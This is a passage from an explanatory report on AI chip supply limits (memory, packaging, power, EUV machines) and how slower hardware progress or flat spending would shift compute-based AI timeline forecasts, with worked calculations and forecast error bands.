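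AI companies have almost no other HBM customers to displace. Memory makers can still convert production lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but this causes a shortage of memory for phones and computers.

### What limits output before the machines do

Several other parts of the supply chain have held back AI chips or are doing so now. The dates below mainly follow Patel.

| Constraint | When it is tightest | How quickly it can expand |
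|---|---|---|
| Packaging | around 2023 to 2025 | Capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years |
| Power and data centres | around 2025 | A data centre can take less than a year to build |
| Memory, logic wafers and clean rooms | 2026 and 2027 | A new chip factory takes two to three years |
| EUV machines | from 2028 or 2029 | ASML may raise output 2.5-fold in three years |

For 2025, Epoch AI points to packaging and HBM as the limits, while Patel also lists power. Both can be right, because packaging and HBM limited how many chips companies could make, and power limited how many they could run.

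Packaging expanded quickly because it is much simpler than making the chips. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to estimates used by Epoch AI. Power is harder to expand, but data-centre owners can install gas turbines on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. Google has paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

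Memory looks like a longer-lasting problem. ASML said in April 2026 that memory makers had sold their entire output for the year and expected shortages to continue. It now expects its sales to them to grow about 75 percent in 2026. New machines need a clean room, the dust-free hall where chips are made, and a clean room started in 2026 may not be usable until 2028 or 2029. Faster machines and upgrades help because they add output without using more floor space.

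The shortage of EUV machines may begin earlier than Patel expected, since ASML thinks its planned output will fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. Clean rooms could still be the tighter limit in 2027, because a chipmaker without enough of them could not use extra machines.

### Making AI chips without EUV

If EUV machines were scarce, chipmakers could also make more AI chips at 7 nm with DUV. Patel thinks they might do this if compute became valuable enough to justify the higher cost and power use. But he expects these chips to trail newer ones by more than the difference in peak speed. Large models run on many chips at once (DeepSeek used 160 to serve one of its models), and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. Smaller transistors let designers keep more of the work on a single chip.

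Patel's main example supports this only partly. He says Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as Hopper, the H100's generation, when two large Chinese models produce 100 tokens (pieces of text) a second for each user. Both generations use the same family of manufacturing processes, so the gap must come mostly from chip design, packaging and networking. Designers could bring some of those improvements to 7 nm chips, as Patel acknowledges, and Huawei already joins two dies in one package to make up for its older process.

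ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026, twice its output of standard EUV machines, and plans to increase capacity by 30 percent in 2027. But making a 7 nm chip with DUV takes many more exposures than with EUV, and manufacturers of memory and older chips also need DUV machines. DUV could raise the limit on AI chip output, but only by using more electricity and factory space per unit of compute.

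## Projecting compute growth in AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Many timelines start from a projection of compute, so slower transistor shrinking and a shortage of EUV machines could both push their dates back. The delay depends mainly on how fast spending grows. While AI developers multiply their spending every year, most forecast dates would move back by only a year or two even if chips stopped improving entirely. Once spending levels off, better chips become the main source of extra compute, and the same halt could delay those dates by seven years.

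### From dollars to effective compute

The compute that goes into training a model is a product of four factors:

training compute = spending on chips × price-performance × training time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. At $26,000 each, Epoch AI's price for 2025, $1 billion buys about 38,000 H100s, not counting the cost of servers and networks. Each chip is rated at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Dean (2025) assumes 40 percent utilisation in *Compute Forecast*. At that rate, a 90-day training run on all the chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

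Spending and price-performance can each grow for many years. Training time can grow much less, because a run that lasted two years would finish with outdated chips and methods.

Forecasters usually multiply physical compute by a factor for algorithmic progress and call the product "effective compute". If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the calculation, the factor is three. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Moore's law gave an 11-fold gain over the same period. The 44-fold figure counts all 90 of AlexNet's passes through the data, but AlexNet reached almost its final accuracy after 62, and counting only those would lower the gain to 30-fold.

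Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, break down the growth in effective compute in similar ways:

| Growth per year | Korinek | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Higher spending | 2.8 times | 2.5 times |
| Better algorithms | 2.5 times | 3 times |
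| Effective compute | 10 times | 11 times, rounded down to 10 |
| Share due to chips, counted in OOMs | 15% | 17% |

Korinek inferred the growth in spending from the growth in training compute and Moore's law. Training compute doubled every six months, or grew 16-fold in two years, and Moore's law accounted for a factor of two, so spending must have grown eightfold. This calculation uses Moore's law as a stand-in for price-performance, but the implied improvement, a factor of 1.4 per year, is close to the rates that others have measured for AI chips.

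### Hardware assumptions in timeline models

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when a developer could afford it. Its median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years, which means compute per dollar would grow 1.32× a year. Measured rates for AI chips have mostly been higher, at about 1.40× to 1.49× a year. Over six years, growth of 1.49× a year instead of 1.32× gives about twice as much compute per dollar, which equals only half a year of growth in training compute at 4× a year. Cotra's hardware assumption was therefore a little pessimistic, but it explains little of why 2050 now looks late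 to many forecasters.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept the brain-based estimate but dropped the fixed rate of hardware progress. It splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks that AI gradually takes over, so chips improve faster as AI gets better. With Davidson's original settings, the model gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can do. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that compute and algorithms then both advanced faster than Davidson had expected, and that newer data alone moves the median about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

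Dean's forecast is part of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. He counted chips instead of dollars and projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, because performance per unit of chip area would rise 1.35-fold a year and the area produced would rise 1.65-fold. One of his inputs looks too high. He expected the move from TSMC's N4 to N3 to make Nvidia's chips 1.7 times as fast, but N3E's logic is only about 1.56 times as dense as N5's, and its memory is hardly denser. Design changes can make up the difference, as they did with Blackwell.

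The world's AI computing capacity has so far grown somewhat faster than Dean forecast. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026.

Dean expected growth in AI chip production to fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, once wafers could no longer be diverted so easily from other products. Measured in orders of magnitude, the share of growth in annual compute production that comes from better chips would then rise from 37 to 57 percent, even though the chips would improve no faster.

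The successors to AI 2027 assume slower growth. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, by members of the same group, puts the median date for a "superhuman coder" about five years later than the old model did. Lower projections for the leading company's compute and workforce account for about one of those years, and changes to how the model represents AI's own contribution to AI research account for about two.

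Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about European AI policy, builds on the group's work and projects that annual compute growth will fall from 3.4-fold historically to 2.2-fold today and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limited EUV supply. It measures compute in gigawatts, which excludes efficiency gains. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per watt rose 1.34-fold a year. If that continued, 1.25-fold growth in gigawatts would mean about 1.7-fold growth in operations, with better chips again accounting for more than half of the growth.

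| Forecast | What improves | Assumed growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | price-performance | 1.32 times |
| Davidson | hardware, through research that AI speeds up | no fixed rate |
| Dean | performance per unit of chip area | 1.35 times |
| Genewein and colleagues | compute per dollar | 1.5 times |

The fixed rates measure different things, but they span a narrow range. Over ten years, the lowest gives a factor of 16 and the highest a factor of 58. Developers who quadruple training compute each year make up that 3.6-fold difference in about 11 months.

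### If chips stop improving for seven years

Suppose price-performance normally grows 1.37-fold a year, a little below most measured rates for AI chips, and then stops for seven years. At the end, each dollar buys less compute than the trend implied by a factor of

1.37⁷ ≈ 9.1, or 0.96 OOM.

Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, or 0.60 OOM. The stop therefore costs 0.96 / 0.60 = 1.6 years of growth.

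A forecast would slip by exactly this much if its target lay more than seven years away and chips then resumed improving at the old rate. Forecasts for nearer targets would slip less. Without better chips, compute would still grow 4 / 1.37 = 2.9-fold a year, so reaching 64 times today's level would take 3.9 years instead of three.

The answer is not very sensitive to the growth rate. At the 1.49-fold growth a year that Epoch AI reports since 2023, a seven-year stop would leave price-performance 16 times lower than it would otherwise have been, which would delay the target by two years. A stop in manufacturing progress alone would cause a much shorter delay, because better layouts, larger matrix units and shorter number formats also raise price-performance. If manufacturing supplied a third of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude, as TSMC's stated power savings suggest for energy efficiency,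 losing it would delay the target by about six months.

This calculation assumes that developers keep raising their spending as planned, but worse chips would also make each increase in compute more expensive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 9 GW if trends since 2019 continue. Without any gain in performance per watt after March 2025, the same machine would need about 42 GW. Some developers might spend more to compensate, while others would give up on machines they could no longer power.

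### When spending levels off

Spending on compute cannot grow at its recent pace for long. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If that grew 2.9-fold a year, it would pass 1 percent of today's world output in three years and all of it in a little over seven. Fast growth could continue for a few more years, but forecasters cannot assume it will last until 2040.

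The table repeats the seven-year stop with flat spending and adds algorithmic progress at 3× a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use.

| | Growth per year with better chips | Growth per year without | Delay from a seven-year stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending grows, physical compute | 4.0 times | 2.9 times | 1.6 years |
| Spending grows, effective compute | 12 times | 8.8 times | 0.9 years |
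| Spending flat, physical compute | 1.37 times | none | 7 years |
| Spending flat, effective compute | 4.1 times | 3.0 times | 1.6 years |

The loss is 0.96 OOM in every row. With flat spending it wipes out all the growth in physical compute that seven years would have brought. (The world's stock of chips would keep growing for a while, because each year's purchases add to those still in use, but the compute that a fixed budget can buy would not.)

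Better algorithms partly offset the setback in the last row. Genewein and colleagues make a similar calculation for running a model instead of training one. If hardware and algorithms together cut costs fourfold a year, work that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. If algorithms alone cut costs threefold a year, the cost would still fall to about $17,000.

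But algorithms may not keep improving at the old rate when compute stops growing, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what follows if this is the main constraint. They forecast the "time horizon", a measure from the research organisation METR that gives the length of the software tasks AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model works as follows:

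1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the algorithmic multiplier.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute E. The rate of improvement is dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, where a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more.
3. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as E.
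4. If E and C grow at the same rate, effective compute grows in proportion to physical compute. The steady trends of 2019 to 2025 then imply that the time horizon's growth rate is also proportional to that of compute.

Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this claim on two families of language models, each using the same algorithms at several sizes. A single slope relating compute to time horizon, both on logarithmic scales, explained 91 percent of the variation within the families. The gains flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, and the researchers did not consider the test decisive.

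In the test above, if only chips stop improving, the growth rate of compute falls by 23 percent and the time horizon doubles every nine months instead of seven. If only spending stops growing, the doubling time rises to 31 months. Five doublings, or a 32-fold increase, would take about three years on the old trend, just under four without better chips, and 13 without growth in spending. If both stopped, growth would eventually end.

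Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending plans, which imply slower growth from about 2028, to project that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay was seven years. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so these delays come entirely from slower spending growth, and a hardware slowdown would add to them.

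The model's weakest point is its assumption that people and AI systems contribute to algorithms only by running experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress accelerates without extra compute. In a version that includes researchers' labour, algorithms can keep improving while compute is flat, provided the labour supply grows. In most simulations of the AI Futures model, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AGI.

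A hardware slowdown therefore matters least to forecasts of AGI in the next few years. Chips ordered by 2028 will mostly use processes that TSMC has already announced, and spending is still rising fast. Forecasts for the mid-2030s depend more on when spending levels off than on chips. The slowdown matters most to long-range forecasts like Cotra's 2050. If compute per dollar grew 1.37-fold a year from 2026 to 2050, compute would become about 1,900 times cheaper (3.3 orders of magnitude). Other sources of growth could not easily replace that gain if chips stopped improving and algorithmic progress depended on better chips.

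### Extrapolating with error bands

Most of these forecasts extend a past rate of progress. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested how well this works in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, which compared six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies. They made forecasts using only the data up to a past date, then checked them against later data. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, did best. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did nearly as well, according to the paper's abstract as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019).

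The two formulas are hard to tell apart because they agree whenever production grows exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two formulas' errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases.

They diverge when production stops growing, which matters for forecasts that assume flat spending. Suppose AI chip production has doubled every year, then stays flat. Cumulative production at that point is about twice the last year's output, and seven more years at that level raise it 4.5-fold, or 2.2 doublings instead of seven. If each doubling had improved price-performance 1.37-fold, price-performance would only about double over those seven years instead of rising ninefold. This overstates the slowdown, since AI chips also benefit from what manufacturers learn by making other chips. Still, a forecaster who ends spending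 growth but assumes hardware progress continues at the same rate is probably too optimistic.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, showed how to put error bands on such forecasts. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the average change per year and nₜ is random noise with standard deviation K. In an ordinary trend line, a bad year has no effect on the next. In a random walk, every surprise moves the starting point for all later years, so the errors accumulate. If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error is roughly

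K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from surprises that accumulate over time, and the τ²/m term comes from not knowing the true drift. More data reduces only the second term. Farmer and Lafond also found that good and bad years tend to come in runs, which widens the bands further. After they allowed for this, the formula matched the errors of about 6,400 past forecasts for 53 technologies, made up to 20 years ahead.

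AI chips have too short a record to measure K well, but across the 53 technologies K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in logarithms. For growth of 1.37-fold a year, that gives K ≈ 0.26. With 18 years of data and Farmer and Lafond's correction for runs, the bands look like this:

| Years ahead | Central forecast of price-performance | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times | 0.8 to 2.3 |
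| 3 | 2.6 times | 0.8 to 8.6 |
| 7 | 9 times | 1.1 to 75 |
| 10 | 23 times | 1.6 to 340 |

On this estimate, the probability of seven years with no progress is about 2 percent. That is an extreme case, but a forecaster who reports only "9 times" omits almost an order of magnitude of uncertainty in each direction.

The bands can also be too narrow, as they were for transistors. In Farmer and Lafond's data, which cover 38 years, the cost of a transistor fell 39 percent a year (μ = −0.50, K = 0.24). Extending that trend from 2011 gives a 400-fold fall by 2023. The wafer prices and densities for TSMC's 28 nm and N3E processes imply a fall of about 2.1-fold, more than four standard deviations from the forecast. The two sets of prices are not strictly comparable, but that could hardly explain a 190-fold gap. The trend had changed, and past fluctuations around it did not indicate how large the change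 would be.

More recent estimates, for 2004 to 2011, already showed costs falling only 18 percent a year. Extending that rate gives an 11-fold fall, which is still wrong but far closer. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts generally improved with a longer record, so using only the last few years isn't a good rule for every technology. It makes sense when there is separate evidence of a break in the trend, such as a rising cost per wafer.

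An extrapolation can directly include the chance that the trend breaks. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75 percent chance to growth of 1.37-fold a year and a 25 percent chance to 1.13-fold, the gain in energy efficiency that TSMC's plans imply without improvements in chip design. The expected gain over seven years is then 0.81 OOM instead of 0.96, a difference of only three months of growth at 4× a year. The 25 percent is a judgment, and stating it lets readers substitute their own.

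### The research effort behind the trend

A steady trend can require growing effort to sustain. In a 2017 paper that Hernandez and Brown quote, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density every two years by then took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise over about 45 years is growth of 6 to 7 percent a year. Density grew at a constant percentage rate, so progress per researcher must have fallen about as fast, halving roughly every 11 years.

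If the industry then stopped adding researchers, chip progress would slow gradually, and after 11 years density would grow half as fast as before. The finding also makes the recent slowdown look worse, since chipmakers now double logic density only every seven or eight years while spending more than ever on factories and equipment. But Bloom and colleagues measured density, and AI chips have improved much faster than density. The research productivity of chip designers who find better ways to multiply matrices may have changed differently.

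### Estimated ceilings

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, whose 2022 estimate of price-performance some forecasts still use, also estimated when GPUs would stop improving. In *Predicting GPU Performance*, they assumed that transistors could not shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom, and concluded that the current kind of GPU would plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second. The size of an atom is a poor basis for predicting the date, because gates are still about 50 nm apart. The ceiling also applies to the speed of one GPU at 32 bits, while AI developers mostly use numbers with fewer bits and can join several dies in one package.

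Energy gives a more useful ceiling, because power already limits both chips and data centres. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu studied CMOS, the standard technology for logic chips. They added up the energy a chip must use to switch transistors and charge wires, plus what it loses to leakage, and estimated a maximum of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. That is roughly 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. If efficiency improved 40 percent a year, it would reach that level after 16 years, around 2039. Measured from the B200's rated 9 × 10¹² operations per joule, efficiency could still rise about 500-fold, which would take until the early 2040s at the same rate.

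Such a ceiling hardly affects forecasts for the next ten years, but it rules out extending a 40 percent trend to 2060 with current technology. Progress would probably slow well before the ceiling, as engineers used up the easier savings.

### Trusting the trend or expecting a break

The best reason to trust the price-performance trend is that it has several sources. It continued after clock speeds stopped rising because designers added matrix units and used lower-precision number formats. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment, hardware and energy can continue until 2030, and treats changes in investor sentiment or policy as more credible threats than technical limits. Many earlier warnings that scaling would end also proved wrong.

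However, the newer sources of growth can run out too, especially the use of shorter number formats. The statistical support for long trends is also weaker than it looks. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave nuclear power out. Even among the technologies they kept, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, although the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years.

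People who expect a break in the trend can point to transistor density and cost per transistor, which are no longer improving as fast as they once did, and to the growing research and capital each new process takes. If AI chips are built from transistors that hardly get cheaper, improvements in their price-performance should eventually slow as well.

The reply to forecasts of a slowdown is that growth hasn't slowed yet. Epoch AI's figure of 1.49-fold annual growth since 2023 covers years when transistor density was already growing slowly, and Nvidia's margins are so high that prices could fall a long way without any technical progress. This is stronger evidence against an imminent stop than against a gradual slowdown. For the years to 2030, 1.3- to 1.5-fold annual growth is a reasonable assumption. For the 2030s, forecasters have good reason to use a lower central rate, because they can name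 the gains that will run out but not what will replace them.

### AI that speeds up chip research

AI might make up for a shortage of human researchers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that automated research will produce more numerous and more efficient AI systems, which then do still more research. If progress per researcher halves every 11 years, AI that doubled the effective workforce would offset 11 years of decline. Davidson built this possibility into his model.

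Other forecasters expect much less from hardware automation in the short run. Dean thought that AI companies would put most of their automated research into software. He raised his estimate of the average 2027 chip's performance per unit of area from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, mostly because of specialised chips for running models. The AI Futures model leaves out hardware automation, but one of its authors allowed for it in his personal forecast. Largely for this reason, he put the chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60 percent, compared with the model's 43 percent.

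How soon AI could help depends on what it improves. A better chip design can use existing processes and factories. Developing a better manufacturing process requires experiments on real wafers, which take months to pass through a factory, so a thousand AI researchers could spend much of their time waiting for the same results. Making more chips requires new factories, which take two to three years to build, and more EUV machines.

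Suppose AI doubled the growth rate of price-performance today, from 1.37-fold to 1.88-fold a year, but the improvement took three years to reach chips in large numbers. After seven years, price-performance would be 32 times today's level instead of nine times. The extra factor of 3.5 equals 11 months of compute growth at 4× a year, or four years of growth if spending were flat and chips improved at the old rate.

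Lead times also slow the growth of spending. Epoch AI argues that investors will probably scale up compute in roughly tenfold steps, checking the returns from each before funding the next. Growth of 4× a year allows about 20 months per step. If larger projects needed three years per step to wait for power plants and chip factories, compute would grow only 2.2× a year. AI can shorten the design work and perhaps the planning, but the power plants and factories would still take time to build.
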